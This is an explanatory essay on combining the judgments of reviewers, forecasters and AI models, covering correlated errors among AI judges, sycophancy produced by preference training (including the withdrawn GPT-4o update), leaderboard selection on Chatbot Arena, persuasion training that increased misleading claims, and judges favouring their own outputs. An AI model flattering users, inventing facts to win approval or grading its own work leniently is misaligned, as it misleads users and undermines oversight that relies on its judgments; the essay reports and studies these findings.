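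The problem should be rare among forecasters whose questions are settled quickly. It is more likely with forecasts about the distant future, when the evaluator has little evidence except how the experts compare. Even then, she can prevent it by judging each expert separately, because the model's experts are honest when they care only about their own reputation.

### When the evaluator misjudges the advisors

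The algorithms above rely on a record of past answers. Without one, somebody who also makes mistakes has to judge the advisors directly. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) models this problem using scientific conferences, where reviewers recommend accepting or rejecting a paper and senior chairs decide how much weight each reviewer deserves.

If a chair knew that a reviewer was right with probability p, the best weight for that reviewer's vote would be ln(p/(1 − p)). In one of the paper's examples, five reviewers have accuracies of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, so their best weights are 0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0.85 and 2.2. The most accurate reviewer outweighs the other four combined, so the weighted decision always matches that reviewer's vote and is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for a simple majority.

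The chair doesn't know these accuracies. She has an accuracy of her own, c, and estimates each reviewer's accuracy as the probability that the reviewer agrees with her:

cp + (1 − c)(1 − p) = 1/2 + 2(c − 1/2)(p − 1/2).

A chair with c = 0.6 thinks the best reviewer is right only 58% of the time and the weakest ones 52%. Her weights are far too small, but only their relative size matters, and she still ranks the reviewers correctly. The decision is right 89.8% of the time, almost as often as with perfect knowledge. If c were 0.4, all the weights would have the wrong sign, and the decision would be right only 10.2% of the time.

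The paper compares panels of different sizes by simulation. Here are the results when the accuracies of reviewers and chairs are all spread evenly between one half and one:

| Reviewers | No chair | One chair | Two chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.897 | 0.936 | 0.937 |
| 6 | 0.897 | 0.951 | 0.953 |
| 7 | 0.929 | 0.964 | 0.964 |

Adding one chair to a group of five reviewers with no chair improves decisions more than adding two reviewers does. Once there is a chair, another reviewer helps, but a second chair adds almost nothing. Abramowitz and colleagues find the same pattern when high accuracy is rarer, as long as nobody is less accurate than a coin toss. The formula for the chair's estimate suggests that a second chair adds so little because any two competent chairs rank the reviewers in the same order and weight them in similar proportions, so averaging their weights changes few decisions.

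A chair is less useful when some people may be less accurate than a coin toss. If accuracies are spread evenly over a range that starts below one half, a single randomly chosen chair usually makes decisions worse, and everyone should be a reviewer under simple majority rule. An incompetent chair does more damage than an incompetent reviewer because the chair reverses everyone's votes instead of casting one bad vote. If accuracies instead cluster around a typical value, one chair helps when that value is moderate, but a simple majority of reviewers does better once it reaches about 0.8.

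These simulations assign people to the two roles at random. A conference that chose its chairs for their past accuracy would be less likely to appoint a bad one, but it would lose some of its best reviewers. Abramowitz and colleagues leave open whether the most accurate person should be the chair.

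## Panels of AI models and how many independent votes they hold

Finding a dozen good reviewers or forecasters takes time, but a dozen AI models can answer the same question within minutes. Developers can ask one model the same question repeatedly, with its answers varying by chance, and adopt the most common one. Google's Gemini Ultra, for example, achieved a record score on a test of general knowledge by voting over 32 answers to each question (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024, *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*). Developers can also put the question to models from different companies, or have several models, which researchers call "judges", grade answers that another model has written.

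A model that answers separately is just as accurate on a panel of thirty as on a panel of three, so panel size has no incentive effect. With a fixed set of models, it has no selection effect either. Only the information effect remains, and it depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. Training by the same evaluator may cause models to share mistakes, but the calculations here apply whatever the cause.

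### The effective number of votes

Let ρ be the correlation between two models' errors across a set of questions. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same questions. If n models each have error rate e and every pair has the same correlation, the share of models that err on a question has variance

[e(1 − e)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With independent models, the second factor would be 1. A smaller number of independent models would have the same variance as the correlated panel, and that number is

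effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from survey sampling, where it corrects for respondents who resemble one another.

| Models | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.3 |

The effective number of independent votes cannot exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.44, nine models count as two votes, and adding more models would never raise the count to three.

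The formula measures how much averaging reduces the models' errors, not how likely the majority is to be right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show this with three advisors who are each right 70% of the time and whose errors have a correlation of 0.52. All three are right on 50% of questions, exactly two on 30% and none on 20%. The formula counts them as only 1.5 independent votes, but their majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more often than the majority of three equally accurate independent advisors (78.4%).

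A much worse panel can have the same individual accuracy and correlation. If all three advisors are right on 60% of questions, exactly one on 30% and none on 10%, the majority is right only 60% of the time, less often than a single advisor. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, trace this point to a 2010 paper by Kaniovski, who calculated the best and worst majority accuracy that a given individual accuracy and correlation allow.

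### Nine judges that count as two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine judges from seven companies: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge answered 1,000 questions from each of four tests. On MNLI and SNLI, it decided whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On AlphaNLI, it chose the more plausible of two hypotheses, and on RewardBench, the better of two responses to a prompt. For the first three tests, the correct answer was the most common choice among 100 people.

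| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority accuracy if judges erred independently | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

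The last row comes from a simulation in which judges made the same kinds of error as the real ones but voted independently. On MNLI, all nine real judges were wrong on the same 51 questions, while the simulation predicted fewer than one.

The best single judge beat the panel on three tests and almost matched it on the fourth. But an evaluator without a record of correct answers might have to pick a judge at random, and the average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI questions, compared with the panel's 72.0%. This 4.5-point gain also shows that the panel isn't literally equivalent to "two votes", because two independent votes, with ties settled by a coin toss, are right no more often than one.

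Kohli tried several ways to improve the panel. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the MNLI score by only 0.2 points, and no reliable method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulation. Asking the judges to reason step by step made things worse, raising the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

Choosing judges from different companies did not help much either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies, had an error correlation of 0.60, higher than the 0.44 between the two OpenAI models. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the seven remaining judges counted as 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the original nine judges did.

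Kohli concludes that question difficulty explains little of this gap. On MNLI, it accounts for 6.8% of the gap, or 13.5% when the questions are divided more finely. But Kohli measures difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed. A question that is clear to people but misleads AI models therefore counts as easy, and the errors that models share on it look like a lack of independence. Some of the errors are also debatable, because on 22 of the 51 MNLI questions that every judge got wrong, no answer had the support of half the annotators.

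### Questions that are hard for every model

If some questions are harder than others for every model, the models' errors will be correlated even if nothing else connects them. Suppose 80% of questions are easy, and each model is right on them 90% of the time. The other 20% are hard, and each model is right on them 30% of the time. Even if the models err independently on any given question, their errors have a correlation of 0.34 across all questions, because a mistake by one model suggests that the question is hard.

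| Models | Majority accuracy, easy questions | Majority accuracy, hard questions | Majority accuracy, all questions | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.780 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.216 | 0.821 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.163 | 0.826 | 2.1 |
| 11 | above 0.999 | 0.078 | 0.815 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 3.0 |

The majority does best with five models and then gets worse, even though the effective number of votes keeps rising. More models help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones, for the reason Condorcet's theorem gives, and the gains run out first. By the earlier formula for adding two advisors to 2m + 1, the gain on easy questions exceeds the loss on hard ones only if

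0.8 × 0.8 × 0.09ᵐ⁺¹ > 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.21ᵐ⁺¹, or equivalently (0.21/0.09)ᵐ⁺¹ < 8.

This holds for panels of one and three models but not for a panel of five. In an earlier example, where accuracy was 0.7 on most questions and 0.3 on the rest, the majority's accuracy kept rising as the panel grew because gains and losses shrank at the same rate. The decline occurs when accuracy on the hard questions is closer to one half than accuracy on the easy questions is.

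Chen and colleagues studied this pattern for repeated answers from one model. If a share α of questions are easy, with accuracy p₁, and the rest are hard, with accuracy p₂, they show that when accuracy rises and then falls, it peaks at about

n = 2 ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

In the example this is 4.9, which agrees with the table.

They also tested GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on 500 fact-checking questions. As they increased the number of answers per question from two to 1,000, the accuracy of its most common answer rose and then fell. On one easy claim, it gave the right verdict 67% of the time, so the most common of many answers would almost always be right. On a hard claim, it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so the most common of many answers would almost always be wrong. Newer models will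 make this kind of error on fewer questions, but sampling more answers cannot correct a model on any question where its most likely answer is wrong.

The decline comes from simple majority rule, since the extra answers still carry information. With 101 models in the example, about 90% agree on the right answer to an easy question, while about 70% agree on the wrong answer to a hard one. An evaluator who knew this could reverse every majority smaller than about 80% and would nearly always be right. She would need a good record of past answers to find the cutoff, as when correcting for pandering legislators, and she would have to be confident that the models will err in the same way on new questions.

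### Whether stronger models err more alike

Several studies have measured how often models from different developers make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

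When a question has more than two options, the share of models that must choose the right answer for it to win depends on how often mistaken models choose the same wrong one. If there are four options and the wrong answers are evenly spread, the right answer will win a large vote as long as slightly more than 25% of the models choose it. But suppose one wrong option is popular enough that two mistaken models agree 60% of the time, and the other two wrong options are equally common. The popular option attracts about three quarters of all wrong answers, and the right answer needs 43% of the vote to win.

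Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, even after the researchers allowed for these similarities.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if they err independently. The paper therefore measures how far agreement exceeds this level, as a fraction of the largest possible excess. If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their score would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For equally accurate models choosing between two options, this score equals ρ. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts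 for each model's confidence. When models of similar accuracy from different developers were compared, the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty did not explain the trend.

Faulty answer keys could explain part of the measured correlation between models' errors. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of questions, and every model's answers to those questions are counted as errors. If the models err independently on 30% of the other questions, their measured correlation is only 0.04. If they err on just 3% of the others, it is 0.39, because the faulty questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors. Goel and colleagues chose tests on which the models still made many errors, so faulty keys are unlikely to account for their whole result. Measurements are less reliable on tests where the best models score above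 95%.

More recent measurements mostly agree with the earlier ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a September 2026 preprint, reports a mean error correlation of 0.42 on RewardBench between leading judges from different companies, about the same as between Google's Gemini judges. It does not identify the cause. Leading judges had an error correlation of only 0.07 with less accurate judges whose parameters anyone can download. A leading judge paired with one of these therefore counts as 1.9 independent votes, while two leading judges count as 1.4.

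A more independent judge may also be wrong more often, so the mixed pair is not necessarily the better choice. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that the panel with the most independent evidence does not always have the most accurate majority.

Average correlation can also understate how often all the models on a panel are wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on two sets of questions and found average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38. All 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in the other, or about 3% of each, so no method of choosing among their answers could have been right more than about 97% of the time. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlations predicts far fewer of these joint failures, and would need correlations of 0.88 and 0.64 to match them. The discrepancy remained when the comparison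 included only one model per company, though the counts of joint failures are small.

The highest correlations come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth 1.2 independent votes. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because even excellent forecasters will all be wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

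There are exceptions to the trend. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.12 across 62 tasks, while the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other. The study measured how far responses departed from what the task required, not whether answers were right, and the 0.12 comes from a single pair of strong models. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 calculation problems and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash had lower correlations with most of the others, between 0.38 and 0.54. An evaluator should therefore measure the correlation on the kind of question she plans to ask before paying for a larger panel.

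Shared errors also distort judges' grades, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understate that of stronger ones, whose correct answers they sometimes reject. In one case from Goel and colleagues, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Adding similar judges would not correct such an error, because they would tend to make it too.

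### What a divided panel tells the user

A user usually sees how the models voted but not which answer is right, and may take disagreement as a sign that the panel has failed. Sasahara and colleagues calculate how often a panel would look divided even if its members were independent and equally accurate. They count a panel as visibly split if at least two advisors are on each side. For n advisors with accuracy p and error rate e = 1 − p, where n is at least four, a visible split has probability

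1 − pⁿ⁻¹(p + ne) − eⁿ⁻¹(e + np).

The first subtracted term is the probability that at most one advisor is wrong, and the second is the probability that at most one is right. Both shrink towards zero as n grows, so a large panel is almost always split unless its members are perfect. With 20 advisors of accuracy 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the user sees a split 61% of the time.

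As a panel grows, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority only if each advisor's accuracy, p, is below 0.8. This first happens at six advisors when p = 0.6, at 14 when p = 0.7 and at 32 when p = 0.75. With 14 advisors and p = 0.7, the panel splits 95.3% of the time and the majority is right 93.8% of the time. The threshold is 0.8 because the chance of a near-unanimous panel shrinks roughly in proportion to pⁿ, and the chance of a wrong majority roughly in proportion to [4p(1 − p)]ⁿᐟ². The first shrinks faster only if p² < 4p(1 − p), which means p < 0.8.

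The majority continues to improve as a panel grows beyond 14 advisors, so reaching that number is no reason to stop adding more. A panel can be split and still have a correct majority, as happens 89% of the time with 14 advisors. Sasahara and colleagues suggest using the crossing point to choose panel sizes for experiments on how people react to disagreement.

A user can learn more from the size of the majority. By the earlier rule for votes beyond a tie, an 8–6 majority with p = 0.7 has an 84.5% chance of being right. That is lower than the 93.8% the user had reason to expect before seeing the vote, so the user is justified in trusting this answer less.

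When the models all find the same questions hard, a close vote should lower that trust much further. The next table uses the earlier easy and hard questions to compare eleven such models with eleven independent ones of the same average accuracy, 0.78.

| Vote | Chance the majority is right, independent errors | Chance the majority is right, shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | above 99.9% | 98.4% |
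| 10–1 | above 99.9% | 94.3% |
| 9–2 | above 99.9% | 81.0% |
| 8–3 | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| 7–4 | 97.8% | 26.8% |
| 6–5 | 78.0% | 33.3% |

A 7–4 vote here usually means that the question is hard and the majority is wrong, though someone who assumes the models vote independently would see it as strong evidence for the majority's answer. Votes of 7–4 or 6–5 occur on 10% of questions. Taking those questions to a person who could answer them reliably would raise the user's overall accuracy from 81.5% to 88.6%, whereas adding more models would lower it.

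Unanimity is also weaker evidence when advisors' errors are correlated. When Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer to an MNLI question, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would have been right almost every time. When any of the nine disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues simulated 14 advisors who were each right 70% of the time and whose errors were moderately correlated. All 14 were wrong on about one question in 66, compared with one in 20 million for independent advisors.

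In the same simulation, the correlated advisors split on 63% of questions, well below the 95% expected if they were independent. This suggests that a user with a good estimate of the models' accuracy can treat unusually frequent agreement as a warning of shared errors, even without knowing the answer to each question. Frequent agreement is not proof of shared errors, because models also agree often when the questions are easy or when their accuracies differ.

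A system that reports only the majority's answer hides all of this from the user. Sasahara and colleagues propose testing three alternatives: showing every vote, showing the votes with the margin and an estimate of confidence, or giving one combined answer while letting the user inspect the panel. They recommend keeping a minority's warning of a serious risk visible whichever alternative works best. If two of eleven models see signs of cancer in a scan, the patient's doctor should know, even if the other nine are probably right.

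## AI models trained and selected by one evaluator

The calculations for panels of AI models treated each model's accuracy as fixed, but developers change it when they train a model to give answers people approve of. In preference training, a model writes several answers to the same question, people or other AI models rate them, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. The developer then compares finished versions and releases the one that scores best. Customers choose among the released models, often using a public ranking, or leaderboard.

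Training and selecting AI models resembles reelection, because an evaluator who cannot fully check the advice keeps what she approves of. Leaderboards and release decisions are the closest parallel, since the evaluator uses them to keep or reject whole models. In preference training, the developer instead alters a model whose answers people dislike, and the altered version then advises everyone.

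### Agreement without a wish to be kept

A politician panders in order to stay in office, but a model can come to pander without wanting anything. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 10% of the time and corrects them otherwise. When raters see one answer of each kind, they prefer the agreeable one 55% of the time. The developer samples two answers to each question, keeps the preferred one and retrains the model to imitate the answers kept. If s is the current share of agreeable answers, the next version's share is

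s² + 2s(1 − s) × 0.55 = s + 0.1s(1 − s).

The share rises only to 10.9% after the first round, but it passes one half after 23 rounds. The developer has only selected among answers, though to an outsider the result looks like an incentive effect, as if the model had learned what its raters wanted to hear and decided to say it.

The example also lacks a check that limits pandering by politicians. Voters who expect pandering become suspicious of popular choices, so politicians gain less from making them. A user who rates a single answer doesn't know how often the model agrees with other users, so she has no reason to discount its agreement with her.

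### What human raters reward

The preference of 55% was an assumption. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a preference of this kind in training data published by the AI company Anthropic. They used a regression to estimate how features of an answer, such as being truthful or matching the user's beliefs, affected which answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. People also tended to prefer truthful answers, so a model trained on this data would be pushed both to tell the truth and to agree with the user, which conflict whenever the user is wrong.

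*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human choices between answers. Because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, the study used an AI grader to classify each user's claim as well as the answer. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and in votes from the website Chatbot Arena, but only 52% of the time in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

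Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the results depended heavily on who was rating. In the Chatbot Arena data, raters chose the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 3 points in Anthropic's data and −2 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback does not simply teach models to flatter. They recommend using more representative raters, and reweighting the data before training so that the pressure to agree is not concentrated where users need correcting. They did not train models on these choices, so the study measures raters' preferences, not how closely a trained model would follow them.

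### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

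OpenAI then repeated the error when it decided to release the model. Results from its standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval. No test before release specifically measured flattery. The user trial could not independently check the thumbs-up ratings, because both measured whether users liked the answers.

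A model can do a lot of harm before its evaluator notices and rejects it, because a single version advises so many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. It has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials go well.

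### AI raters and user profiles

Developers increasingly use AI models as raters, and a harmless-sounding instruction can lead these raters to reward agreement. Without mentioning flattery, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

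They then trained a small Llama model on these criteria. For each question, the model wrote a group of answers, and training made those with above-average grades more likely. The method divides the difference between each answer's grade and the group average by the spread of grades in the group, so even a small bonus for agreement can strongly influence training when the answers are otherwise equally good.

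The study compared 20 values that the researchers picked because they seemed likely to reward agreement. For each value, they trained one copy of the model to emphasise it and another to favour its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies that emphasised the values agreed when they should not have in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the copies that favoured the opposites. The gap had been 0.3 percentage points after ten steps and 1.7 after 500, so it was still growing when training ended. With 20 values chosen at random, emphasising a value increased mistaken agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

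A model can also agree with more of a user's beliefs if it is told what they are. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised unwarranted agreement by an average of 7 points. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Models agreed most often with the users who seemed least open to correction. Without a profile, they agreed with these users 34% of the time, compared with 14% for the users who seemed most open.

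Without a profile, the models' rates of unwarranted agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. Adding the profile raised the rate by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Approval-based training therefore does not make every model flatter its users, and someone who wants honest advice may gain more from choosing the right model than from adding several others.

### Competing for a simulated audience

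An audience that cannot check the facts may reward invented ones as well as flattery. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, campaign for politicians and attract attention on social media. A model wrote two messages for each of 1,024 product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles. GPT-4o-mini then simulated all 20 members of the audience, each with a different biography, who commented on the messages and chose one.

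One method trained the model to imitate the message most of the audience preferred. A second method, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then tested the models on new products, candidates and articles, and used GPT-4o to flag false or misleading content. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Task and model | Contests won against untrained version | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
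|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Training increased misleading content in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not check the claim against the description.

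Some of the increases are small. Llama's sales pitches included about three more misleading messages per thousand, which the paper's abstract describes as a 14% rise. The abstract pairs this with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the other training method. Qwen's social media posts changed much more, from about 17 misleading posts to 49 out of 1,024.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and other demographic facts instead of biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign messages again became more common, but election disinformation did not increase on average. They also showed pairs of sales pitches from the Llama model to real people, who preferred the trained version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the gain in approval carried over to humans, at least for sales. The experiment did not test whether real customers would punish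 false claims after receiving the product.

Every contest had two messages, so the experiment cannot show whether more competitors would make misleading content more common. A simple calculation shows why the number of competitors could matter.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

Suppose an evaluator scores n candidates, which may be answers or whole models, and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the candidate's quality plus an error. Let quality and error be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

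The highest of 16 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's score averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that score, and the winner's quality averages 1.25 standard deviations above the average candidate's. Adding candidates raises the winner's average quality and error by equal amounts.

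The evaluator still benefits from choosing among more candidates, because very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. The most likely way for a candidate to score 2.5 is through fairly high quality and a fairly large error in its favor. A quality of 1.25 with an error of 1.25 is about five times as likely as average quality with an error of 2.5.

With heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are much more common, a single huge error becomes the likeliest explanation for a very high score. For example, suppose the evaluator scores 99% of candidates perfectly, but the other 1% happen to exploit a flaw in her scoring. The flaw adds a bonus that is unrelated to quality, and varies so widely that the candidate with the largest bonus always wins. If no candidate exploits the flaw, the best one wins. Otherwise the winner is of average quality. Here is the winner's average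 quality, in standard deviations above the mean:

| Candidates | No errors | Normal errors | Rare but huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

The flawed evaluator does better than the one with normal errors with 16 candidates, but much worse with 100. Beyond about 23 candidates, each additional one does more to increase the chance that some candidate exploits the flaw than to improve the best honest candidate. With 1,000 candidates, the flawed evaluator does about as well as picking at random, even though she scores almost all of them perfectly. A test with few candidates would not reveal the problem.

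### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that helped shape the reputation of many AI models, is a real case of choosing the best of many candidates. Its users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of contests. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard.

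They submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model to show that luck alone can move a model up the ranking. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is ordinary. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Singh and colleagues simulated how much a company would gain from testing many versions privately, but their results are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The gain depends on how much the versions differ. If they are identical and each receives 3,000 votes, chance moves a score by about 6 points, and the best of 50 would score about 14 points too high. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the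 gain at about 11 points. LMArena also argues that the gain soon fades as new votes arrive. Another 3,000 votes for the published model would halve it.

New votes cannot remove an advantage that comes from appealing to voters' tastes, and LMArena does not think they should. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the organisers called it "a positive thing" if testing helps companies build models that millions of people prefer. That is a fair reply if the leaderboard is meant to measure preference. But the ranking can mislead someone who reads it as a measure of accuracy, because voters may prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one.

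Meta tested a version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena that was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to a statement by LMArena that Willison (2025) reproduces. LMArena had to add the publicly available version separately. The site, now called Arena, requires companies to confirm in writing that the model they tested is the one they will release (Arena, 2026). This prevents a company from substituting a different model, but the company can still choose the version that voters like best.

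Companies can also train on the questions they collect from the site. Singh and colleagues trained otherwise similar models with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the site, but helped little on other tasks. A model can therefore do much better with one evaluator without becoming much better in general.

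### Why a larger panel keeps a shared bias

Adding models to a panel that decides by majority removes errors that differ from one model to another, but not a bias that they all learned from the same evaluator. The majority can follow that bias more reliably than any single model would. Suppose each model sides with a mistaken user 60% of the time, independently of the others. By Condorcet's formula, a majority of 101 such models sides with the user about 98% of the time. If training had raised the rate only to 40%, a larger panel would usually correct the user. Large legislatures fail in the same way as the 60% panel once their members suppress too much unpopular evidence.

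Panels that grade answers can amplify a much smaller bias. Suppose an honest answer is two points better than an agreeable one on a 100-point scale, but every grader has learned to add four points for agreement. Each grade has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of ten points, and the answer with the higher average grade wins.

| Graders | Chance that the better answer wins |
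|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 9 | 34% |
| 25 | 24% |
| 100 | 8% |

A single grader makes so many random errors that its four-point bias toward agreeable answers hardly matters. A hundred graders average away these errors but not the bias they share, so they consistently choose the worse answer. If half of all answers are agreeable, the bias gives the graders' errors a correlation of only 0.04, which would look harmless to someone measuring their independence. An evaluator who knew the size of the bias could subtract four points from agreeable answers, but to estimate it she would need some questions whose answers she had checked another way.

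### Judges that favour related models

AI judges can be biased towards particular models as well as towards agreement. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge their own and one another's work against objective requirements, such as writing without commas or producing code that passes a given test. A program could check every requirement, so the researchers knew which verdicts were wrong. They divided how often a judge passed its own failed work by how often it passed the failed work of unrelated models.

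On the coding tasks, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time, so the high ratio affected few of them. When Pombal and colleagues compared work that was similarly hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, which suggests that the ratio isn't high only because a strong model's failures are harder to spot. The largest Gemma and Qwen models didn't favour themselves, with ratios of about 1 and 0.8. Several judges also favoured models from their own family.

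The bias can change rankings when the criteria are more subjective. On a test of medical conversations, after adjusting for its general strictness, GPT-5 gave itself four to five points more out of 100 than a committee of judges from five model families did. The smallest Gemma model gave itself nearly 11 points more. No program could check these verdicts, so they were compared with the committee's opinion rather than with known correct answers.

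A committee of judges from five families reduced the bias on the objective tasks but did not eliminate it. To see why, suppose five judges err independently and decide by majority. Each wrongly passes a failed answer 20% of the time if an unrelated model wrote it and 40% of the time if a related model did.

| Judges related to the author | Chance that a failed answer passes | Compared with an author who has no relatives on the panel |
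|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 1.0 times |
| 1 | 8.9% | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 13.1% | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 31.7% | 5.5 times |

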